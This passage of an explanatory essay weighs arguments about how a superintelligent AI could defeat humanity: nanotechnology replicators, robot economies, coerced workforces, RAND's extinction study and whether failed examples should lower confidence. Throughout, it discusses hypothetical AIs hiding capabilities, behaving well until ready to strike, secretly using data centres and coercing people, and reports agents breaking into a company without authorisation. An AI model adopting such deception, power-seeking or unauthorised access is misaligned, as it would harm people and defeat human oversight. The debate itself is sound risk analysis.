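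Finney thought this comparison was unfair to the attackers. Machines that can inspect every cell on the planet would be among the most advanced applications of nanotechnology, yet Freitas matched them against replicators that waste more energy than a plant. He argued that replicators "could have wiped out the world ten times over" by the time anyone could build such a defence. Yudkowsky added that if sentries in the human body can detect attackers, then attackers can detect the sentries and hide. He compared Freitas's analysis to calculating that a computer can reject wrong passwords almost perfectly and concluding that the Internet is secure. People can't reliably protect their own computers, even though they can inspect every part of the memory.

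Bill Joy, who had warned about replicators in *Wired*, thought a worldwide shield of this kind was too dangerous to deploy. Freitas and Merkle answered that a ban on the technology would mostly stop responsible people from building defences and leave everyone exposed to whoever ignored it. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, repeated his advice to improve monitoring and put defences in place early, and compared this to how cities prepare for fires. The comparison is reasonable if many groups have the technology and a few misuse it.

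Freitas's defence assumes that both sides have roughly equal technology. In Yudkowsky's scenario, only the AI has molecular machines, so it would be attacking a world without sentries, nets or cell monitors. People could have these defences only if they had already developed the technology or other AIs had developed it for them. Otherwise they would have to rely on microscopes, medicine and air filters. These might slow an attack or save some people in sealed buildings, but nobody has shown that they could clear the air of replicators that multiply within hours.

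### Early failures

The first AI to attempt such an attack might not be a superintelligence. titotal (2024) argued in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that the most overconfident AI will probably attack first, fail and alert everyone. No AI can wait forever, because people may discover it or a stronger AI may replace it, and it is extremely difficult for an AI to work out when it is ready to defeat humanity.

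titotal illustrated this with a simple simulation. A thousand hostile AIs each estimate how many years of preparation they need. The right answer is ten years, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. The most overconfident one typically attacks after about four years. With only ten AIs, the first attack usually comes after seven or eight years, which is still too early.

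In the same model, if each AI is equally likely to guess too low or too high, and they guess independently, the chance that none of *n* AIs attacks too soon is (1/2)^*n*. For three AIs this is one in eight, and for ten it is about one in a thousand. But this result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Copies of one model might all make the same estimate, in which case a thousand copies would behave like one AI. An AI that knew its estimate was uncertain could also add a large safety margin. titotal acknowledged this possibility but doubted that every AI would be so cautious.

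titotal also conceded that the argument fails if one AI goes from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful in a very short time, since no weaker AI would have a chance to attack first. Yudkowsky considers such a jump likely and titotal considers it very unlikely. A rapid jump in thinking would not remove the bench work, though, and an AI that spent two years developing molecular machines would give less careful AIs two years in which to do something alarming.

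One incident gives a little evidence about how quickly people notice misbehaviour by less capable systems. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. People can evidently detect some AI misbehaviour within days when it disturbs computers that somebody is watching, but this is only weak evidence that they would detect an AI that took care to disturb nothing.

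In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) agree that weaker AIs may cause accidents. They maintain only that a superintelligence would give no warning of its own. They also doubt that people would draw the right lesson from an earlier disaster. An AI company could blame human misuse, or say that the faulty system was too stupid and that the solution is a smarter one. They point out that COVID did not lead governments to ban the riskiest research on viruses, even though many experts thought a laboratory accident might have caused it.

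titotal expects a much stronger reaction, and mentions the security measures that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the damage that the Chernobyl accident did to nuclear power. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same attacks to make a different point: the United States responded partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. These examples suggest that a frightening event can produce a very large response, but that the response often follows plans people already had. A failed attack by a weak AI could therefore prevent a later hidden one if governments were already prepared to halt the development of stronger systems. It would do much less to help them find a tonne of machines scattered through the air.

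## Whether more ordinary means would be enough

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center in California, doubts that anyone will have to look for such machines. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his June 2022 reply to "AGI Ruin", he agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking control away from humanity. But he thinks that before any AI can win decisively with nanotechnology, weaker ones will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research.

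### The AIs that would come first

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI hides what it can do until it is ready. Christiano thinks training makes this difficult, because developers keep adjusting a system toward whatever performs best on impressive tasks, which weeds out systems that hold back. He therefore expects people to see an AI do something slightly less impressive before anyone trains one that could develop molecular machines. He also expects the first AIs that take on large engineering projects to combine many smaller skills and to work in teams that at first include many people. Work on molecular machinery would then begin as an ordinary research project that many people knew about.

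This argument is persuasive about an AI's general level of ability but less so about particular plans. An AI could be very good at the chemistry its developers reward and still not disclose a use for it that they never asked about. The argument also assumes that ability grows fairly smoothly from one system to the next. Christiano and Yudkowsky had debated that assumption before without agreeing, and Christiano says he mostly states his disagreements here without arguing for them.

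The boring ways he describes could still be fast. He thinks an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup that leaves people little chance to resist. He also guesses that AI might go from only doing research to controlling killer robots everywhere in less than a year.

If AIs have instead advanced human research, defenders might have much better tools, perhaps even something like Freitas's sentries. But a commenter in 2023 thought a hostile superintelligence might use nanotechnology to destroy even a world full of trustworthy superintelligences, because people might not yet trust the friendly ones to police the natural world.

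### Several hundred million remote workers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. Training such an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computers that trained the first one, in about 2036, could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers until there were billions of them.

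Karnofsky leaves aside whether AIs would want to attack people and asks what would happen if they all did. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. People could still switch off the servers, so the AIs would first need a base that nobody would shut down. Human allies might own it for them, or the AIs might secretly use a company's data centre while appearing to do their jobs. They could then build up robots and weapons until they outmatched the world's armies. He expects some warning signs, but notes that rebels usually avoid hopeless attacks and then all start fighting at once when they see a chance to win. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Wiblin and Harris (2023) interviewed him about this idea and about why hostile AIs might not kill everyone.

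Having so many AIs would help more with desk work than with physical work, because even a hundred million remote workers can't pour concrete, and adding more of them doesn't make a slow experiment finish sooner. The AIs would also have to cooperate with each other against people. If half of them stayed loyal to people, people would have hundreds of millions of helpers too. Copies of one model might cooperate more readily than strangers do, but nobody knows whether they would keep cooperating through a long conspiracy.

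"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, includes a similar story as one of its two endings. Governments trust a hostile AI and help it build up a robot industry. After about two years the robots can manage without people, and the AI then kills nearly everyone.

### What a data centre needs from people

The AI in that story builds its industry before it kills anyone, and Yudkowsky thinks any sensible AI would have to. In December 2023 a commenter suggested that he use pandemics as his example because people might find them easier to believe. He replied that a disaster that only kills people can't replace molecular machines in his argument, because an AI needs its own means of making power and computers before it can do without the people who run them. Molecular machines would both kill people and replace human industry.

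Many stories about hostile AI overlook its dependence on the people who keep data centres running. The table gives estimates of how long a data centre could operate if those people disappeared. The estimates are rough because nobody has tried it.

| Need | People who supply it now | Time without them |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Grid controllers, power station crews, fuel suppliers, line repairers | Hours to days on most grids, then a day or two on backup generators |
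| Cooling | Technicians who look after pumps, fans and water treatment | Weeks to months |
| Repairs | Technicians who replace failed chips, disks and cables | Years, with fewer and fewer working machines |
| New chips | Chip factories and their thousands of suppliers | Until the old chips wear out |

Chips last longer than one might expect. In 2024, engineers at Meta reported on 54 days of training their Llama 3 model with 16,384 chips. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Faulty chips or chip memory caused roughly half of these stoppages. Software restarted the training almost every time, but somebody had to replace the dead chips. At that rate, about 9 percent of the chips would fail in a year. Even if nobody replaced any, half would still work after about seven years, as long as they had power and cooling.

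An AI that killed its operators would therefore need to take over the electricity supply at once, but it could put off making chips for years. Another commenter suggested to Yudkowsky that ordinary robots, with somewhat better planning and control, could keep such an AI going. Yudkowsky answered that existing robots under a moderately intelligent AI could not put a collapsed economy back together. The commenter replied that the robots wouldn't have to, because most of the economy exists to feed, house and entertain people, and an AI could let all of that collapse. The commenter added that the AI could run at reduced power for a while, but admitted not knowing many relevant details, such as how much equipment wears out each year or how hard it is to keep different kinds of power station running.

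Yudkowsky then said he rather expected that a superintelligence, as opposed to a moderately intelligent AI, could rebuild the economy with existing robots. This is a large concession, because the AI in his scenario might then not need molecular machines for the second job. The commenter concluded that an AI might decide to remove people long before it had any advanced nanotechnology.

This would be very hard with today's machines, however. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, fewer than one for every 700 human workers, and most of those robots stand in one spot in a factory. They can't climb a pylon or clear a blocked water intake. A superintelligence might use them to build more useful robots, but it would have to do so before the electricity failed.

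Yudkowsky's requirement also applies only to an AI that plans ahead and cares about what happens to it afterwards. One of titotal's overconfident AIs might attack without a way to keep its computers running. It would eventually shut down, but it could kill people before then.

### Robots that build robots

An AI could avoid the problem by waiting until robots do most physical work. *The industrial explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, divides this change into three stages. First, AIs direct human workers, which could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and even with today's physical technology, their factories could copy themselves about once a year. Nanotechnology comes last. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the case for an economy that eventually doubles every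 week. In Yudkowsky's scenario, molecular machines free the AI from needing human industry, but in Forethought's account robots do this before molecular machines arrive.

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated the robot stage in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder used US government tables for 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. Using more of that output to build factories would achieve little, because there would be nobody to work in them. If factories could make their own workers, nearly all output could go into expansion.

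The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. In its simplest form, the condition is

*x* = *Ax* + *gBx*

Here *x* is the list of what every industry produces in a year. *Ax* is what the industries use up, including replacements for worn-out equipment, and *Bx* is the equipment and buildings they need to have. Whatever is left over after replacing what they use can enlarge the stock of equipment and buildings, which then grows at the rate *g*. The economy doubles every ln 2/*g* years, so a growth rate of about 0.69 a year doubles it in one year, which is roughly what Binder finds. Allowing for construction time lengthens the doubling time somewhat, though to well under two years, and giving up fossil fuels would bring it closer to two.

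These rates apply once the robot economy exists. Binder expects the first doubling of total output, starting from today's factories, to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two, while robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions of machines within a few years. A few jobs that only people can do would not slow growth much at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that task and support a twentyfold expansion.

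The calculation is more solid than most forecasts about advanced AI because it rests on records of what real factories use. But it assumes that an AI able to do every remote job could also run robots well enough to replace every kind of manual worker. In support of this, Binder points out that people have used remote-controlled arms for skilled work since the late 1940s, so the hardware mostly lacks a good enough controller. The tables also treat all semiconductor manufacturing as one industry, though the most advanced chips depend on machines that only a handful of companies can make. A robot economy that could build everything except those machines would still depend on people.

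Using robots would give humans much more warning. An industry grows about a thousandfold in ten doublings. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, ten weeks at one a week, and about two days at one every five hours, which might be possible for sunlit micron-sized machines. An AI might not need all ten doublings, but with robots even two or three would take years, and nobody can hide tens of millions of robots and the power stations that supply them.

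People might not treat any of this as a warning, though, because they would be building the robots themselves to make money. Binder thinks factories might even hire more human workers during the boom. Governments would know how many robots there were, but not whether the AIs controlling them would stay loyal. The AI could wait until people had built everything it needed and then attack suddenly.

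### People kept at work

An AI that didn't want to wait could keep some people alive to run the power stations. In 2023, a commenter described to Yudkowsky a version of this in which the AI uses threats to control a small, carefully chosen workforce and makes it build the beginnings of a new industry while everyone else dies. The commenter had tried the story on fewer than ten people, who seemed to find it more convincing than nanotechnology.

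The plan needs very little new technology, so an AI could try it sooner than the other plans, without a surge in robot production that could alert people beforehand. But afterwards the workers would know what had happened, and they would be operating the equipment the AI depended on. Occupying armies have kept railways and mines running with local workers, but they have needed many guards. An AI with few robots would have to rely on some of its captives to guard the rest.

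An AI that can wait might do better to pay people, without telling them what they were working for, than to coerce them. That would look much like Forethought's first stage, in which AIs direct human workers. People could then spend years building the AI's industry.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

All these plans assume that an AI could kill everyone, or nearly everyone, with ordinary means. RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined this in a 2025 study. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team of three began with a sceptical hypothesis: nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether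 it would try. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes the work as war games, but Vermeer describes an analysis of three familiar dangers: nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

Nuclear weapons did not meet the standard, because the team thought some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and cold even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. They judged that engineered disease could plausibly cause extinction, although communities that isolated themselves would be a serious obstacle. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but the team thought deliberately producing much stronger greenhouse gases on a very large scale might not.

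According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed:

1. It would have to adopt human extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the danger.
3. It would have to persuade people to help and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep going without people to support it.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these four capabilities would fail. They thought causing extinction would be immensely difficult, but they could not rule it out. They also considered it plausible that someone might create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer opposes halting AI development over this risk, because people would lose benefits they care about to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most harmful gases, watch for pandemics and fund research on AI safety.

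The fourth item is close to Yudkowsky's requirement. Yudkowsky says the AI would need its own industry to keep its computers running, while RAND says it would need to keep operating after society collapses because it would still have to find the survivors. Their agreement is some evidence for the requirement, since RAND's team started out doubting that AI could cause extinction at all.

RAND set a stricter standard than an AI might care about. Killing 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer notes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But an AI that already had its own power stations, factories and robots might have little to fear from a few thousand people in hiding, so it could defeat humanity without meeting RAND's standard. The study also covers only dangers that people already understand, so it can't show whether a superintelligence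 would invent a better method, as the lower-bound argument claims.

Current AI systems fall well short of RAND's list. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found them incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to physical systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some recent AI agents have acted maliciously on their own, so some of these abilities exist in at least an early form.

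### A replicator that biologists worry about

Mainstream scientists have mostly ignored Drexler's replicators, but many of them take the danger of mirror life very seriously. Mirror life would also be an engineered replicator, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates and some who had worked toward making mirror cells, published a warning about it in the journal *Science*. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade, but they concluded that one might escape many of the natural checks on ordinary bacteria and do widespread, irreversible harm. They recommended that nobody create one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

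The warning weakens one of the sceptics' arguments against dangerous replicators, that cells are already close to the physical limits of efficiency and so leave little room for anything to outcompete them. A mirror bacterium would be dangerous because living things have not evolved defences against it, even though it would be no more efficient than an ordinary bacterium and would contain no diamond. An engineered replicator could therefore do great harm without being more efficient than a cell.

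Mirror life gives much weaker support to the rest of Yudkowsky's argument. A bacterium can't maintain a power station or make chips, so it would do only one of the two jobs. The scientists did not claim that it would kill everyone, let alone all at once. Their estimate of at least a decade also shows how much laboratory work it takes to turn a plausible idea into a living organism, even in a field with far more data than mechanosynthesis. They warned about the organism before anyone had made it, which suggests that people can sometimes act on a danger while it is still theoretical.

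### Whether intelligence brings power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt a premise that Yudkowsky, Christiano and Karnofsky largely share. In "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025), they argue that intelligence differs from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today can alter the planet's climate because they have knowledge, tools and institutions that people thousands of years ago lacked, though their brains were much the same. An extremely clever AI could still have little power if nobody gave it access to the things it needed.

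Yudkowsky would reply, as he did about guns in 2008, that people invented those tools by thinking, and that a faster mind could invent them sooner. How much sooner depends on how long the physical work and experiments take, since human inventors also had to mine the ore, build the furnaces and see what worked.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to hand over power to AI slowly. Factories got little benefit from electric motors until nearly forty years after the first central power stations, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes could kill people. They argue that an organisation will want to see an AI make less important decisions reliably before letting it make important ones. Organisations can also limit what an AI has access to, monitor it and keep ways of stopping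 it.

These are serious objections to Karnofsky's scenario, in which people give AIs control of robots and weapons because it is useful. They apply less to an AI that behaves well in every trial because it is waiting to act, since its good record would persuade people to trust it. Limits on access would still help against such an AI, provided companies kept them even when a competitor gained by dropping them.

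Binder thinks slow adoption would delay a robot economy but not prevent it. He expects AI workers to spread more like skilled people joining a workforce than like cars or railways, and notes that people took up generative AI faster than they did personal computers or the internet. Since nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he calls a few extra years for adoption "a rounding error". That is reasonable in a forecast of economic growth, but those years could matter a great deal to people trying to find out whether the AIs running their factories are hostile.

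## What follows if the example fails

If somebody proved that the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario could never work, he would still expect a superintelligence to win, either by one of the more ordinary routes or by a method nobody has thought of. Whether he could stay as confident depends on how much of his confidence came from the machines.

### What an example can prove

A student might claim that there is a prime number between 90 and 180 and give 91 as an example. The example is wrong because 91 is 7 times 13, but the claim is still true, since a nineteenth-century theorem guarantees a prime between any whole number greater than 1 and its double. The mistake hardly matters if the student knew the theorem, but a student who had only the example no longer has any reason to believe the claim.

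One working example would be enough to prove that a superintelligence would have some decisive way to defeat people, so the claim could still be true if molecular nanotechnology failed. But an example supports the claim only to the extent that it is likely to work. Someone who thinks only that nobody has ruled molecular machines out, and gives them a 5 percent chance of working, needs other evidence to put the claim's probability above 5 percent.

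Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that the lower bounds from nanotechnology are "sufficient to carry the point". If the example fails, his conclusion could still be true, but he would need another reason for it, and he has no mathematical proof to use instead. He would have to rely on the general argument that greater intelligence wins, which is based on human history and comparisons such as chess. Many people who doubt the nanotechnology example also doubt that argument.

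Other parts of his list depend on the machines to different degrees. In point 3, he argues that developers must get an AI's goals right the first time an AI is dangerous, and he describes five kinds of dangerous AI. Two can build a "nanosystem", one can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, one can manipulate people as if they were machinery, and one can improve itself until it fits one of the other descriptions. If the machines were impossible, most of these descriptions would still apply, but it would be less clear how such an AI could go on to kill everyone.

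The broader case for AI danger requires an AI that would try to take power from people and some means by which it could succeed. It doesn't require everyone to die at once, or at all, because a permanent loss of control would be bad enough. Molecular machines support only the claim about means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) disputes the claim about goals. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same things to achieve them, such as power and resources. Thorstad argues that the case for danger needs a strong version of this idea and that none of the leading defences establishes one. If he is right, the case lacks support for a claim it needs, even if the machines would work. If he is wrong, the case may survive without the machines.

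The physicist Michael Nielsen also separates the question of whether any means exists from whether a particular candidate would work. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of people. Nielsen says that nobody knows of one yet, and that whether one exists is a question about nature and technology in general. AI matters because it might quickly find a recipe that people would have taken centuries to find, or would never have found. Even an obedient AI could pose this danger, since a person could ask it for the recipe. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require such a recipe, because a superintelligence could use an expensive and very difficult method. Evidence that no cheap recipe exists would therefore be more reassuring about malicious people than about a superintelligence.

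### The sinking ship

Commenters on titotal's 2023 article about diamondoid machines argued about what a failed example shows. One said an AI wouldn't need diamond because it could use engineered organisms. Another thought that people who switch mechanisms like this should become at least a little less confident in the conclusion, especially if they have cited the first mechanism for years.

This critic imagined a woman called Alice who keeps warning that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. After she has said so ten times, Bob, an expert on heat and steel, explains why the boilers are safe. Alice answers that the ship will sink anyway, because it will hit a sandbar. She could still be right, but her listeners should trust the prediction less than before.

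A defender of Yudkowsky replied that the comparison left out the reason for expecting the ship to sink, which was that it had a saboteur on board. In this version, people kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship, and an exploding boiler was one possible answer. The critic accepted the change but argued that if people had always explained the danger from a lone saboteur by pointing to the boilers, learning that one couldn't blow them up would still be some evidence that the ship was safe.

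The defender then rewrote point 2 of "AGI Ruin" as a warning about MacGyver, a television hero who gets out of trouble with improvised tools, and had Bob write a long, sceptical reply about boilers. After reading the reply, the defender would think an explosion less likely but would still put the chance of MacGyver sinking the ship at 56.4 percent, since any change would be too small to measure. The defender also asked how large a change the critic had in mind.

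The critic didn't give a number but made two more arguments. First, if supporters gave the ten clearest ways for MacGyver to sink the ship and all ten turned out to be impossible, people would surely become less worried, so a single failure should count for something too. Second, if supporters had refused to give any examples and simply insisted that MacGyver was skilful enough, most people would find their case weaker, and losing an example moves the real case closer to that one.

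The defender preferred a comparison with chess, where a flaw in one predicted line of play is little evidence of how the stronger player will do. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a failed example refutes the whole argument, but the critic had claimed only that it should lower confidence somewhat. titotal claimed even less, telling another reader that the article was about one proposed method and was never meant to debunk AI risk as a whole.

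### How far confidence should fall

Some invented numbers show what the two commenters disagreed about. Suppose someone is 80 percent confident that a superintelligence would have many ways to win, in which case a well-chosen example would work 70 percent of the time. The other 20 percent goes to the possibility that it would have few ways, in which case the example would work only 10 percent of the time. If the example fails, the new confidence in "many" is

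(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.24 / 0.42 ≈ 57%

If the example had worked, confidence in "many" would have risen to about 97 percent. Anyone whose confidence would have risen on learning that the machines work has to lower it on learning that they don't.

The size of the fall depends heavily on how the person chose the example. In each row of this table, the starting confidence is 80 percent:

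| The example | Chance it works if there are many ways | Chance it works if there are few | Confidence in "many" after it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surest method anyone knows | 95% | 10% | 18% |
| A well-chosen method | 70% | 10% | 57% |
| A method chosen because it is easy to explain | 20% | 5% | 77% |
| A method whose success has nothing to do with how many others exist | 10% | 10% | 80% |

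A lower bound is supposed to be something we can be sure of, so someone who calls the machines a lower bound seems to belong near the top of the table, while someone who calls them only an illustration belongs near the bottom. Either position is reasonable, but nobody can fairly use the first to persuade people and then switch to the second when the example meets objections. The middle rows seem fairest to Yudkowsky, because the detailed analysis that led him to choose nanotechnology makes it easier to check than most methods, though not necessarily more likely to work.

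The defender's unchanged 56.4 percent belongs at the very bottom. If an example would work 10 percent of the time when there are few ways to win, it could work at most about 10.4 percent of the time when there are many. Otherwise, its failure would lower the 56.4 percent by more than a tenth of a point. An example so weakly connected to the conclusion would hardly have been worth giving. But the defender has some excuse, because Bob only raised doubts about the boilers.

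Doubts about the example should lower confidence in "many" less than proof that it fails. The original numbers give the example a 58 percent chance of working. If a critique reduces that to 20 percent, confidence in "many" falls to 65 percent, compared with 57 percent if the example is proved to fail. The real situation is closer to doubt, since no critic has proved that molecular machines are impossible, and confident experts are sometimes wrong. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy told President Truman the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives.

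It also matters whether the other methods could fail for the same reason. Suppose there are three more, each with the same chances as the first and each independent of the rest once we know whether there are many ways or few. The chance that at least one of the four works is 86 percent before the first fails and 67 percent afterwards. But if all four depend on the same missing piece, they work or fail together, and the chance drops from 58 percent to zero.

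If the machines failed, the reason would matter more than the failure itself. If the problem were specific to diamond, such as tools that won't release their carbon, an AI that planned to use robots would be unaffected. If even a superintelligence needed decades of experiments to develop a new technology, most plans based on new technology would be set back, but a plan to wait for people to build robots might not be.

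The same calculation applies to the critic's case of ten failures. If the examples were well chosen and independent in this way, two failures would reduce confidence in "many" from 80 percent to 31 percent, three would reduce it to 13 percent, and ten would reduce it to less than one in 10,000. But nobody has tested ten independent methods, and a person who chose them all in the same way may have made the same mistake ten times.

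### Whether anything could refute the claim

Someone who always answers a failed example with "then it would find another way" can never lose the argument. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, of the AI company Mechanize, make a broader version of this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that a reader would expect a book with that title to be full of evidence, and that it isn't. Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, similarly says that the book supports an extraordinary claim with "a daisy chain of thought experiments".

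No finite list of failed methods can refute the claim that a superintelligence could defeat humanity somehow, because there could always be another method. For the same reason, no such list can prove that a superintelligence could never do so, though one working method would refute that claim. Sceptics who claim this is impossible are better off arguing that it is improbable.

A reader of Barnett and colleagues objected to their insistence on empirical evidence, saying that other kinds of argument can also be good. That is true, and people often have to judge dangers that have never occurred. Yudkowsky would add that the most direct evidence would come too late, since in his view the first failure with a sufficiently powerful AI kills everyone. But this explains why the evidence is missing without replacing it, and an argument without much evidence should leave people less certain than the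 book's title suggests.

One commenter asked titotal's critics what, apart from physical difficulty, could count as evidence that a superintelligence can't do something. The question is fair because someone who dismisses every physical difficulty as something a better mind would overcome is no longer making a claim about the physical world. Supporters can avoid this by adding limits. "A superintelligence will find a way" is very hard to test, but chemists and engineers could at least estimate whether an AI with a given amount of equipment could develop such a machine in two years. They could also test individual steps, as AlphaFold 2 did for protein folding, where the result favoured Yudkowsky.

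Secrecy makes the claim harder to check. The commenter who preferred engineered organisms refused to give details, because publishing them might help someone do harm. Another commenter jokingly replied that they knew how to stop any such organism but wouldn't say how, for the same reason. Outsiders can't weigh secret arguments on either side. A third commenter suggested showing the details privately to a sceptic whom both sides trusted, perhaps under a legally binding contract. They also warned that if only believers see the arguments, the people who work on the problem will increasingly be those who were easily convinced.

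Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard for either side to present strong evidence. He thinks people disagree so much partly because, without such evidence, they fall back on prior beliefs, self-interest or group loyalty.

### What a vivid example costs

A reader who rejects the example as science fiction may reject the rest of the argument too. Nielsen thinks people have made a similar mistake with hostile AI, wrongly dismissing all danger from superintelligence because they find hostile AI implausible. In a discussion with Yudkowsky in December 2023, several commenters urged him to use plainer examples. One had got people to take the danger seriously by describing threats not far beyond known biology. A commenter on "AGI Ruin" wrote that even an AI only a little cleverer than most people might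 win, because its copies could cooperate much better than humans do, and reported that this explanation was more convincing than one based on superintelligence.

Yudkowsky wanted an example in which the AI gains its own industry. He also worried that a familiar scenario might make people think of "Hollywood movie plots", in which the heroes defeat the disease and find the AI's hideout. He wanted them to understand that the example was a lower bound and that in reality they would simply fall over dead.

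Yudkowsky's worry is reasonable. A person who hears about a particular attack naturally looks for a defence against it, and that defence may not stop an opponent who can choose a different attack. But one commenter pointed out that tiny killer robots also sound like a film. Another had found it easier to explain that real people may not win just because film heroes do than to persuade anyone to accept Drexler's nanotechnology. A third proposed letting people find their defence and then showing them several other scenarios, each about as plausible as the first. This seems better than relying on one example, because it addresses the worry directly. Each scenario would still have to be plausible, or the list would look like more science fiction.

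Nobody in these discussions measured which approach works. The Astral Codex Ten blog's review of the book, *Book Review*, describes a similar split over tone. People who favour gradual measures think a moderate message keeps academics, companies and governments listening, while Yudkowsky and Soares's institute thinks the public is tired of cautious language and will respond to a blunt warning. According to the review, each side sincerely believes its own message and also thinks it is the more persuasive one.
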